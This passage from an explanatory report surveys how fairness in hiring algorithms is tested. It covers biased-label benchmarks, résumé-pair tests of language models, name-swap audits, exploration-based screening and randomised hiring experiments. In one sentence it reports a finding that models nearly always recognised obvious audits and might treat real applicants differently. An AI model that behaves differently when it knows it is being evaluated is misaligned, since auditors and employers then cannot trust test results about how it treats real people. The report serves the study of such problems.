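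Equalised odds also fails in the earlier example, where supervisors wrongly record half of group B's good performers as poor. The best rule in that example is to accept everyone with a strong test result. According to the records, this rule accepts 20% of group A's poor performers and 40% of group B's, because group B's recorded poor performers include the mislabelled good ones. Equalised odds therefore rules it out. Equal opportunity still allows it because it compares only the people recorded as good. A small difference between two fairness constraints can therefore decide whether a technique finds the best rule.

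Akpinar and colleagues strongly recommend using their tool only on synthetic data, unless the user thoroughly understands the biases in a real dataset. If records already contain an unknown bias, adding a known one leaves no unbiased data to test against. They also warn that results from the tool do not prove that a technique will work, or fail, in practice.

#### When people are missing from the test data

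Demographic parity can mislead if some people are missing from the data, even though, unlike equalised odds, it doesn't use labels. *How to be fair?* proves that even when researchers recover the fair model exactly, its measured selection rates can differ between groups.

Suppose the same two groups, in which 80% of strong testers and 20% of the rest would do the job well, have correct labels this time, but half of group B's good performers are missing from the records. Most of the missing people had strong results, so the share of strong testers in group B's records falls from 50% to 40%. The best rule still accepts every strong tester. On these records it accepts 50% of group A and 40% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.8, although it would accept equal shares of the full groups. Enforcing equal acceptance rates on these records would make the model worse.

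#### Different biases need different techniques

Legast and colleagues injected bias into real data instead of simulated data. They used the exam results of Portuguese school students and the course results of online students at the Open University in Britain, choosing datasets in which men and women passed at nearly the same rate. They treated these results as the truth and biased the training data in several ways and to ten degrees. They compared eight mitigation techniques, four of which appear below. The injected bias concerned group B.

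| Technique | Group B's results marked down | Group B's weaker members missing | Group B's successes and group A's failures missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give records different weights so that both groups have equal success rates | Mostly helped, but hurt accuracy when bias was heavy | Helped | Helped |
| Change the labels of borderline training records to equalise the rates | Helped moderately | Favoured group B too much | Mostly harmful, favouring group B |
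| Change borderline predictions to equalise the rates | Worked best for moderate and heavy bias | Harmful | Favoured group B too much |
| Remove group membership from the data | Usually helped, unless the bias affected most of the dataset | Helped | Helped |

The middle case matters for hiring because, as Legast and colleagues note, women with lower qualifications are less likely than similarly qualified men to apply for jobs seen as male, so the women who do apply are stronger on average. A technique that only raises women's labels and lowers men's will push the model further from the truth.

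Testing on biased data, the usual method, gave misleading rankings of the techniques. In one Open University dataset with marked-down results, two techniques that changed borderline predictions were the best of the eight when tested on the original results, but seemed to do poorly on both fairness and accuracy when tested on the biased data. Three others, including the removal of group membership, looked good on the biased data but had lost a great deal of true accuracy. Legast and colleagues looked for a reliable pattern for working out a technique's true performance from its biased score, but found none.

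Several techniques improved both fairness and accuracy on the original results. Removing group membership probably did well because men and women had nearly equal results in the original data. The datasets also differed in size, in the balance between the groups and in several other ways, so the study can't show which difference made a technique succeed or fail.

### Datasets with two labels for each person

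People's prejudices may not follow a formula, as injected bias does. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, therefore collected biased labels from people. They used the Portuguese student data and treated whether each student passed the exam as the fair label. They gave participants limited information about each student and asked them to predict the grade. A pilot study had found that participants were biased against boys, as the researchers expected from stereotypes of boys as lazy and immature. Researchers can train a model on the participants' predictions and test it against the exam results.

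Lenders and Calders chose exams because every student, unlike a rejected job applicant, had a chance to show what they could do. Their full paper, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), reports that some techniques that did well by the usual method did not when tested against the fair labels.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten techniques on the same data, training every model on the guesses. The fairer models were less accurate when tested on the guesses but more accurate when tested on the exam results. Techniques with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the exam results, so a researcher using only the biased labels would have been inclined to recommend the wrong ones.

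This is better evidence than a simulation because the bias came from real judgements, but the dataset has only 856 records, all of students. The participants also had much less information than a recruiter with a full application, so their errors may not resemble a recruiter's. Defrance and colleagues say that two-label datasets are rare and often small, and call for more of them.

### Learning from a correspondence study

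A correspondence study provides a different kind of benchmark because researchers assign the applicant's group at random. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used a study of age discrimination with 40,208 fictitious applications to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security in 11 American cities. In the data they analysed, employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The team trained models to predict callbacks, as a firm might to automate its recruiters' decisions.

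The usual remedy is to equalise the callback rates in the training data, which Sariola and colleagues did by randomly deleting records of older applicants who received no callback. This does not change the labels on the remaining records. If an employer rejected an older applicant because of age and that record remains, the rejection still counts as correct.

As an alternative, the researchers repaired the labels. The original study had made the applications comparable, so they assumed that callback rates should be equal across ages. They chose which labels to change by using a model to estimate how much each applicant's chance of a callback depended on age. They then changed equal numbers of younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and older applicants' rejections to callbacks until the rates matched. On the full dataset, this takes about 400 changes in each group.

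Unfairness was measured among applicants labelled "no callback", as the gap between the share of younger applicants the model selected anyway and the share of older ones. A positive gap means the model favours younger applicants. The gaps for a random forest, one type of model, were as follows.

| Training data | Test labels | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original callbacks | Original | +3.8 |
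| Equalised by deletion | Original | −3.1 |
| Equalised by deletion | Repaired | +4.2 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 |

Equalising the callback rates left the model slightly favouring older applicants on the original labels but still favouring younger ones on the repaired labels. For a neural network, the gap after equalising was 9.5 points on the repaired labels. When Sariola and colleagues deleted records to double the employers' discrimination, the random forest's results after equalising moved further apart, to 3.8 points in favour of older applicants on the original labels and 13.3 points in favour of younger ones on the repaired labels.

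They also simulated an ordinary applicant pool, in which skills are not spread evenly across ages. Speaking Spanish raised the chance of a callback, and the original study had assigned it independently of age. They deleted records until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. The neural network trained on equalised data then seemed to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels, but favoured younger ones by 27 points on the repaired labels.

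These results are good evidence that the choice of test labels can reverse a conclusion about bias. They are weaker evidence that repairing labels is the best technique, because in the last row of the table the same method produced both the training and the test labels, which gives models trained on repaired labels an advantage. The models also predicted callbacks poorly. Given one applicant with a callback and one without, they ranked the one with the callback higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A repaired label is also only an estimate of what employers would have decided if they had ignored age. The applicants are fictitious, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows their quality.

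### The fairer label is also a judgement

Every test described here depends on a decision about which labels to trust. In the student data, the boys' pass rate was 5.7 percentage points below the girls'. Lenders and Calders treat the exam results as what the students deserved. Legast and colleagues suggest that the gap could be historical bias, and for some of their tests they equalised the pass rates by deleting 117 girls who had passed. A technique that closed the gap would lose accuracy if the original results are trusted and gain it if the gap is treated as bias.

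Exams at least measure what students did, whereas an employer may have only its screeners' judgements. If the screeners in the opening example were right about the eight people in group B, the model that copies the labels is 100% accurate, and the one that selects 20 people from group B is 92% accurate. The benchmark would contain the same 100 records if the screeners were wrong, so it can't show which model is more accurate.

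Suitable data is also scarce. In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) searched a catalogue of more than 200 datasets for research on fairness. Only 22 were tables of records about people, each with a favourable or unfavourable outcome, and 14 of those came from the United States. Only the Portuguese student data was European, recent and freely available. They also tested one mitigation technique on three datasets and got different results on each. On the COMPAS data, moderate settings made the models less fair.

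Only one of the tests with a fairer label, by Sariola and colleagues, concerns hiring. Researchers can test language models on résumé pairs written so that one candidate is better, but this does not provide fair labels for an employer's past applicants. A more careful panel can rarely judge the old applications again. *FAIRLABEL* (2023), which proposes an algorithm for correcting biased labels, explains that the detailed information behind past job and loan decisions is no longer available.

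## Can test cases with a known right answer fill the gap?

Nobody can say for certain which of two real applicants would do a job better, but researchers can write fictional résumés whose ranking is hard to dispute. If two résumés match except that one also lists a skill the job requires, an employer should prefer that one. If they differ only in the applicant's name, the employer should rank them equally. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and colleagues at Princeton University used this idea to test language models without hiring records.

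### Building pairs whose order is known

Castleman and colleagues divide everything on a résumé into attributes that matter for the job and attributes that don't. They then state two axioms, or rules that any sound screener should obey:

- *Strict preference*: if one applicant has every relevant qualification that another has, plus at least one more, the applicant with more should win.
- *Indifference*: if two applicants have the same relevant qualifications, the screener should call a tie.

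The axioms give no answer when each applicant has something the other lacks. To produce pairs that they do cover, the researchers followed these steps:

1. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from Greenhouse, a platform where employers post jobs.
2. A language model sorted the qualifications in each description into required and preferred ones.
3. A model wrote a base résumé with exactly the required qualifications.
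4. It made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones.
5. For equal pairs, it reworded a copy of the base résumé and gave the two versions different signals of race and gender. Some signals were only names. Others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for Black people or for women.

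Language models can favour their own writing, so both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote résumés. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. Anyone can repeat the process with new job descriptions to avoid testing a model on résumés from its training data.

Two measures correspond to the two axioms. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the stronger applicant, and discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it calls a tie. Both are needed, because a model that calls every pair a tie scores 0% on criterion validity and 100% on discriminant validity, while a model that picks the winner by coin flip scores 50% and 0%. Many employers' systems have to rank everyone, so the study also included a version that forbids ties, where each group should win about half of the equal pairs.

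### How the models did

The lower figure in each range below is for résumés that Claude wrote and the higher one for résumés that Gemini wrote.

| Model | Picked the stronger applicant, one qualification apart | Picked the stronger applicant, three apart | Called equal pairs a tie (software engineering jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
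| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

The best three models still missed the stronger applicant in 7% to 18% of the pairs that differed by one qualification, which may be the most common kind of close decision in a competitive pool. Llama 3.3 70B did very well on equal pairs, but only because it called ties so readily, which also made it miss half of the stronger applicants. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B rarely called a tie, and in 65% of its errors on unequal pairs it chose the weaker applicant.

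For the median model, 93% of the errors on unequal pairs were ties. Castleman and colleagues consider a mistaken tie less harmful than a mistaken choice because a person can review the pair. This holds only if the employer has time for that review. If the employer breaks ties at random, the stronger applicant loses half the time.

In one test pair, both résumés describe customer solutions engineers with the same experience, but one summary adds that the applicant is driven by technical curiosity and a passion for new internet technologies. The job description listed this trait, so the test counts it as an extra qualification. Six of the nine models called the pair a tie, which the test marked wrong. A recruiter might well agree with the models, since anyone can write that sentence.

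In another pair, one résumé listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models rated the pair a tie, which again counted as an error. But the job description asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so an applicant without a degree could have met the requirement.

The researchers repeated the test on real, anonymised résumés from Reddit, again adding or removing qualifications. Criterion validity for software engineering jobs fell by 9 percentage points on average, and the models called more ties, but the order of the models stayed roughly the same.

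When the models did favour a group, it was usually a group other than White men. When ties were forbidden, White men won least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. When ties were allowed and the résumés stated group membership explicitly, models picked White men over an equally qualified rival in 14% of cases, compared with 22% to 25% for White women, Black men and Black women. When names were the only signal of group membership, the rates were 10% to 12% for all four groups. For nurse practitioner jobs, GPT-4o-mini chose the Black applicant in 42% of equal pairs and the White applicant in 21%, and called the rest ties.

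### Results on newer models

The newest of these nine models dates from August 2025. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb applied the same method to later models, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. They tested MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download. Like the earlier results, theirs don't cover the strongest closed models of late 2026.

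How well a model did depended heavily on the form of the question. For a backend software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the base résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. Removing three required qualifications lowered the score to 59.5, and adding three extra qualifications raised it to 81.2, so the scores ranked the three versions correctly. But when asked only whether to shortlist the applicant, the model accepted all three versions every time. An employer using only the yes-or-no answers would see no sign that any qualifications were missing.

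Asking directly about each qualification did not always help. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rate for missing ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The researchers also asked 15 experts in the relevant fields to review the pairs, and they agreed with the intended order 81% of the time on average. This is well above chance, but it suggests that experts sometimes dispute an order that is supposed to follow from logic.

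### Changing only the name

Many more studies have tested only the indifference axiom, mostly with name-swap tests, the language-model version of correspondence studies.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. They ranked over 500 résumés by closeness in meaning to each of over 500 job descriptions and looked at the top 10%. White-associated names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

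Those percentages describe how often a difference was significant, not how large it was. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore re-analyses the data with methods that engineers developed for hazards such as nuclear accidents. These methods consider both the severity of a harm and the uncertainty about it. For one model, the paper compares White and Black men among the top 50 candidates for each job. The impact ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1, and it fell below the four-fifths threshold in 55% of cases. With a threshold of 0.666, which the paper derives from a test of statistical significance, only 21% of cases counted as harmful. The measured rate of discrimination therefore depends on a convention, the choice of threshold.

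Wilson and colleagues also examined 28 sets of results from earlier studies of fairness in hiring software. In 21 of them, the researchers reported single numbers with no indication of how much the results varied.

Later studies used chatbots instead of embedding models, and the direction of the score gaps changed. In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai describe having five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Black women scored 0.38 points above White men, White women 0.22 above, and Black men 0.30 below. These small gaps matter near a cut-off. If an employer advances everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants, Black men's chance of advancing falls by 1.4 percentage points and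 Black women's rises by 1.7.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) copied the design of Kline and colleagues' study of large employers, asking each of 14 models for a yes or no on 24,024 pairs of profiles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White applicants than for Black ones. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3 points, and none significantly favoured White applicants. Most of the newer models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

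The results were different for salary estimates. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate what each applicant would earn. Every model's estimates were higher on average for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. Differences by race were less consistent.

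| Study | What the models had to do | Gender favoured | Race favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank résumés by closeness to a job description | Men more often than women | White |
| An, Huang, Lin and Tai | Score each résumé from 0 to 100 | Women | Black men usually lowest |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no | Men in GPT-3.5; women or neither in newer models | White in GPT-3.5; Black or neither in newer models |
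| Castleman and colleagues | Choose between two résumés | Mostly women | Mostly Black |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men | Varies by model |

### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain only part of this. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers have changed how they do post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also suspect, in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, that efforts to correct bias went too far. Neither study tested these explanations directly, and Gao and colleagues' comparison between generations relies on a single model from 2023.

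The same model can also favor women in one test and men in another. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women higher scores in one study but answered yes for men 1.92 percentage points more often in another. GPT-4o-mini chose women over equally qualified men more often than the reverse, but estimated salaries $899 higher for men. Because the measured bias depends on the test, an employer needs a test that uses the same question as its own screening.

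The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When Castleman and colleagues had a person rephrase their prompt, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity fell from 96% to 69%, while the share of equal pairs it called a tie rose from 37% to 89%. The wording of a job description may have similar effects. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites research in which ChatGPT's assessments of applicants reproduced the gendered language of job postings. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, with interview rates favouring Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

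#### Ties and order

Forbidding ties can turn a negligible preference into a large gap. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests, which in some versions hinted at the applicant's ethnic background. When ties were forbidden, the selection-rate ratio in the comparison with Anglo applicants was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called a tie at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared. When models scored the résumés one at a time, the groups differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

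The 0.39 that Chen and Xiao call spurious would be real for an employer whose software must pick one of two equal applicants, because a preference too small to show up in scores can still decide every tie. For an employer that sends ties to a recruiter, results with ties allowed would be a better guide.

The order of the résumés also distorts the results. In Chen and Xiao's forced choices, models overwhelmingly picked the résumé they saw first, whereas the four models in *Can AI Judge You?* favoured the one they saw last. Presenting each pair in both orders balances this out but can hide bias, because a model that always picks the first résumé will select each group exactly half the time, even if it would otherwise favour one.

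Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, and found that the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, 36 comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if no model were biased. They also found that models nearly always recognised an obvious audit as an audit, so a model might treat real applicants differently.

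#### How strongly the résumé signals a group

A test can miss a bias if the résumés only weakly signal the applicant's group. Wilson and Caliskan found that shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased results by 22.2%. Changing how they matched names by frequency could also change whether Black or White names won most tests. Chen and Xiao asked models to guess applicants' backgrounds from the activities section, with no names given. The models were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint.

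Strong signals have a different problem: they can change the applicant's qualifications. Keita and colleagues gave women's résumés phrases such as "people manager" and men's phrases such as "technical lead". When they used the same phrases for both, the name, title and pronouns alone still raised men's salary estimates in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the phrases accounted for the rest. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, so the résumés with different phrases were not an equal pair.

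The size of an effect depends on the statistic used to measure it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports some very large differences between groups using Cohen's d, which divides a gap by the spread of the scores. If a model gives nearly the same score every time, the spread is tiny, so a moderate gap in points can produce a very large d.

### What a model can pass without choosing well

Any screener that awards some points for each relevant qualification, adds them up and ignores everything else will satisfy both axioms, however many points each qualification gets. Suppose a sales job lists a degree, which adds 4 to an applicant's true ability, and sales experience, which adds 10. A screener that awards 10 points for the degree and 4 for the experience will always rank someone with both above someone with one, and will give the same score to applicants with the same qualifications. But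 it will always choose an applicant with only a degree over one with only experience. If members of group B are more likely to have experience without a degree, the screener will undervalue that group, and no pair of this kind will reveal it.

Pairs in which one applicant has every qualification the other has are also uncommon. If a job description lists ten qualifications and each applicant has an independent 50% chance of having each one, the axioms settle only 11% of comparisons. If the chance is 80%, they settle 33%. The rest involve trade-offs that the axioms don't resolve.

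The tester also decides which qualifications count as relevant, usually by taking the employer's job description at face value. Castleman and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for validity, but it is necessary only if the tester has chosen the right qualifications. For example, a model may evaluate candidates better if it ignores their claims of passion for technology, but the test counts this as an error.

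A model could do well on the unequal pairs just by preferring longer résumés. Adding a qualification usually makes a résumé longer, and the researchers dropped pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters. Chen and Xiao found that models forced to choose seemed to prefer the more complete résumé.

None of these studies links a model's test results to how well the people it selects later do the job. Roy and colleagues leave hiring outcomes outside their scope, and Castleman and colleagues point to the selective labels problem as an obstacle. Only one of the 18 vendors in Raghavan and colleagues' review had published validation studies of its models. It remains untested whether a model that picks the stronger résumé 95% of the time would also choose better employees than one that does so 75% of the time.

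## What is learned by hiring people the ranking would reject?

An employer can find out how rejected applicants would have performed only by hiring some of them. In the earlier example of a firm testing a new ranking, hiring the 4 rejected applicants whom the new ranking preferred would have shown whether it beat the old method. But each would have taken a place from someone the firm ranked higher, so if the firm's ranking was right, the firm would have ended up with weaker staff.

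Researchers call this a trade-off between exploitation (choosing the options that already look best) and exploration (trying others to learn about them). An employer that never explores can stay wrong for a long time about the people it rejects. Onuchic's survey describes "learning traps", in which employers learn too little about a disfavoured group to correct their opinion of it. In one model it covers, early discrimination fades if employers learn about workers from good news, such as a notable success. If they learn from bad news, discrimination grows, and workers who started out almost equal end up with very different careers.

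### An algorithm that gives credit for uncertainty

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed a screening algorithm that explores on purpose. They used 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 firm received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The algorithm ranks applicants by

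score = predicted chance of being hired if interviewed + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose education, work history, demographics or other recorded traits are rare in the data so far. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and another has 10% with an uncertainty of 3 points. Their scores are 14.0 and 15.9, so the algorithm interviews the second applicant, who might be much better than predicted. The algorithm adds the new results to its data after every 100 applicants, and the bonus for a given kind of applicant shrinks as results for that kind come in.

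Li and colleagues trained the algorithm on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then had it choose from the later ones, selecting as many people as the recruiters had. They compared it with a standard model that also updates its data but does not raise applicants' scores for uncertainty.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Women's share | Estimated share of interviewees the firm would hire |
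|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with credit for uncertainty | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The standard model cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it without any instruction to do so. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's data, the share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. They also tried a quota that made the standard model's choices match the applicant pool, and the estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10%. They think this happened because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, regardless of how strong its minority applicants were.

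#### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

The last column of the table is an estimate because the recruiters had rejected many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated how those people would have done from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. For example, suppose a model picks 60 applicants of one type and 40 of another. The recruiters interviewed 50 people of the first type, of whom the firm hired 10 (20%), and only 5 of the second type, of whom it hired 2 (40%). The estimated hiring rate for the model's picks is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%. But the 40% figure comes from only five people, and it is too high if the recruiters chose those five for some merit that the data do not record.

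Li and colleagues used the firm's random assignment of applications to screeners to test whether screeners could spot merit that the data missed. A screener at the 75th percentile of generosity passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If screeners could spot such merit, the strict ones should have passed a stronger group. But the firm hired no larger a share of the applicants passed by strict screeners than of those passed by generous ones, which supports the estimates.

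The random assignment also provides direct evidence about people who got an interview only because they were assigned a generous screener. Among them, the firm hired 8.5% of those whom the exploring model scored above the median and 6.3% of the rest. With standard errors of 2.6 and 1.2 points, that difference could easily be due to chance. These people were near the recruiters' cutoff and were not the model's top choices, so the figures don't contradict the 27%, but they support it only weakly.

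Another limitation of the replay was that if the model selected 50 theatre majors and the recruiters had interviewed 5, it could learn from only those 5. Over the 16 months, Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model was learning. They then simulated a steady rise in the quality of one group's applicants, and the exploring model detected it sooner than the standard one. When they simulated a fall in quality instead, the exploring model sharply cut the number it selected from that group, which a fixed quota would not do.

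### A live experiment

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment in which a company interviewed people its screeners would have rejected. An algorithm trained on the company's past job offers scored about 40,000 applications for software engineering jobs and flagged about 800 applicants as having at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of them got an interview automatically, while the other half went through the usual human screening. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

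The screeners interviewed about 50% of the flagged applicants they judged on their own, and automatic interviews raised this to about 80%. Most of the other 20% had withdrawn. If each half had 400 people, that would be 200 interviews against 320. The extra 120 are people the algorithm selected but the screeners would have rejected. Nobody can identify them individually, but the two halves are alike on average, so dividing the extra job offers by the extra interviews gives their pass rate. Cowgill puts it at 37%, or about 44 more offers in this example.

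These applicants were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved. They accepted about 87% of their offers. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted per day. This measure is crude, though colleagues reviewed all new code for quality. The gains came largely from people without referrals, previous experience or degrees from elite colleges.

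Hiding the algorithm's approvals from screeners mattered to the design. Excluding applicants who had withdrawn, screeners agreed with those approvals 60% of the time when they did not know about them and 85% of the time when the company told them. An employer that shows screeners the algorithm's choices will therefore learn less about how their judgments differ from the algorithm's.

The experiment provides no evidence about the roughly 39,000 applicants whom the algorithm scored below 10%, because none of them entered the lottery. Cowgill chose that threshold partly because the company had capacity for only a limited number of extra interviews.

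### Experiments with AI interviewers

Several recent experiments have changed how employers gather information and then followed the applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025).

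Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans, and they were no less productive as workers. According to the study's 2025 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), job starts also rose by 18% and retention after 30 days by 17%. If 100 applicants started work after human interviews and 80 stayed for a month, about 118 would start after AI interviews and 94 would stay, which is almost the same share. The larger intake was therefore no worse by this measure, which suggests that the human interviews had led recruiters to reject some people who could do the job.

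*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on a recruitment platform that employs two of the researchers. In one, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomized whether a recruiter saw the resulting report or only the résumé and its score. Hiring managers, who did not know which recruiter had picked each person, passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. Recruiters with the report picked people who showed stronger skills but had lower résumé scores, so a résumé ranking would have placed these applicants further down.

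The other experiment required the AI interview in a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants. The gap in pass rates was 20 points, but with a standard error of 11.8, the true gap could be zero. Five months later, 23% of those who passed the AI interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, as did 21% of those who failed it and 16% of those who never took it. The share reporting a new job thus differed little between applicants who passed and those who failed, and more between applicants who took the interview and those who didn't. Aka and colleagues interpret this as a sign of motivation.

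An employer can also learn about the people it rejects from how they do at other employers. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three kinds of technology job and had both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score 1,019 recorded interviews. They rejected nobody because of a résumé score. A year later they looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found that the AI's scores predicted job changes, employment and seniority at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. The share of women on the AI's shortlists was also over 10 percentage points higher.

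This design costs far less than hiring people to see how they do, but it replaces one employer's judgement with that of many. If most employers undervalue group B, its members will have worse careers than equally able people outside the group, and an evaluator who shares the prejudice will appear to predict well.

### Using chance that is already there

Employers may already have data from accidental experiments. Cowgill argues that inconsistent screeners sometimes choose people they would usually reject, and that software can learn from the results. Suppose 60% of X applicants and 20% of Y applicants would pass an interview, and prejudiced screeners can choose only one applicant from each pair of X and Y. The software's data show who received an offer and count rejected applicants as failures.

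| How often screeners choose X | Decisions that end in an offer to X | Decisions that end in an offer to Y | Whom the software learns to choose | Pass rate with screeners | Pass rate with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 14% | Always X | 32% | 60% |
| 20% | 12% | 16% | Always Y | 28% | 20% |

The software corrects the prejudice if there is enough inconsistency, but with too little it makes things worse, because it also removes the occasional X applicant chosen by luck. A record of who was interviewed would let an analyst compare the two pass rates directly.

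#### What carries over from bail

Random assignment to strict and lenient decision-makers is a more systematic source of chance variation. Economists have used it in courts, as in the study of bail in Miami and Philadelphia described earlier. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, went beyond comparing people near the bar. They used differences between New York City judges to estimate how often defendants of each race would commit misconduct if all were released. This let them compare release rates for Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates to unequal treatment of such defendants.

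An invented hiring example shows the steps. Applications reach three recruiters at random.

| Recruiter | Share of group A hired | Success rate of A hires | Share of group B hired | Success rate of B hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 75% | 20% | 80% |
| Middle | 60% | 70% | 40% | 75% |
| Lenient | 80% | 65% | 60% | 70% |

In both groups, the success rate falls by 5 points for every 20-point increase in the share of applicants a recruiter hires. Extending this trend to a recruiter who hires everyone gives a success rate of 60% for both groups, so they are equally able on average. Out of 100 applicants from each group, 60 would succeed if hired. The middle recruiter hires 42 of those 60 from group A (60 hires × 70%) and 30 from group B (40 hires × 75%). With this recruiter, applicants who would succeed have a 70% chance of being hired if they belong to group A and a 50% chance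 if they belong to group B.

Random assignment carries over easily to firms such as the one Li and colleagues studied, but the extrapolation does not. Judges in New York release most defendants, so the line has to extend only a short way, whereas recruiters often interview about one applicant in twenty. Suppose one recruiter interviews 4% of applicants and 12% of those interviewed are hired, while another interviews 6% and 11% are hired. A straight line through those points predicts an impossible hiring rate of −36% if everyone were interviewed. Comparing strict and lenient screeners can therefore show something about applicants near the bar, but very little about the whole pool.

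Bail and hiring also differ in how outcomes are recorded. A court records a missed hearing regardless of what the judge thought of the defendant, but a supervisor's rating may reflect the same prejudice as the screener's decision.

### How many random interviews does an employer need?

Random selection across the whole pool avoids extrapolation but takes time. Suppose an employer gives 5% of its interview slots to randomly chosen applicants, half from each group, and wants to know whether the groups differ in how often an interview leads to a hire. If the true rates are 10% for group A and 5% for group B, the number it needs from each group is

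n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] ÷ (pA − pB)²

= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0025 = 431.2, or 432 people

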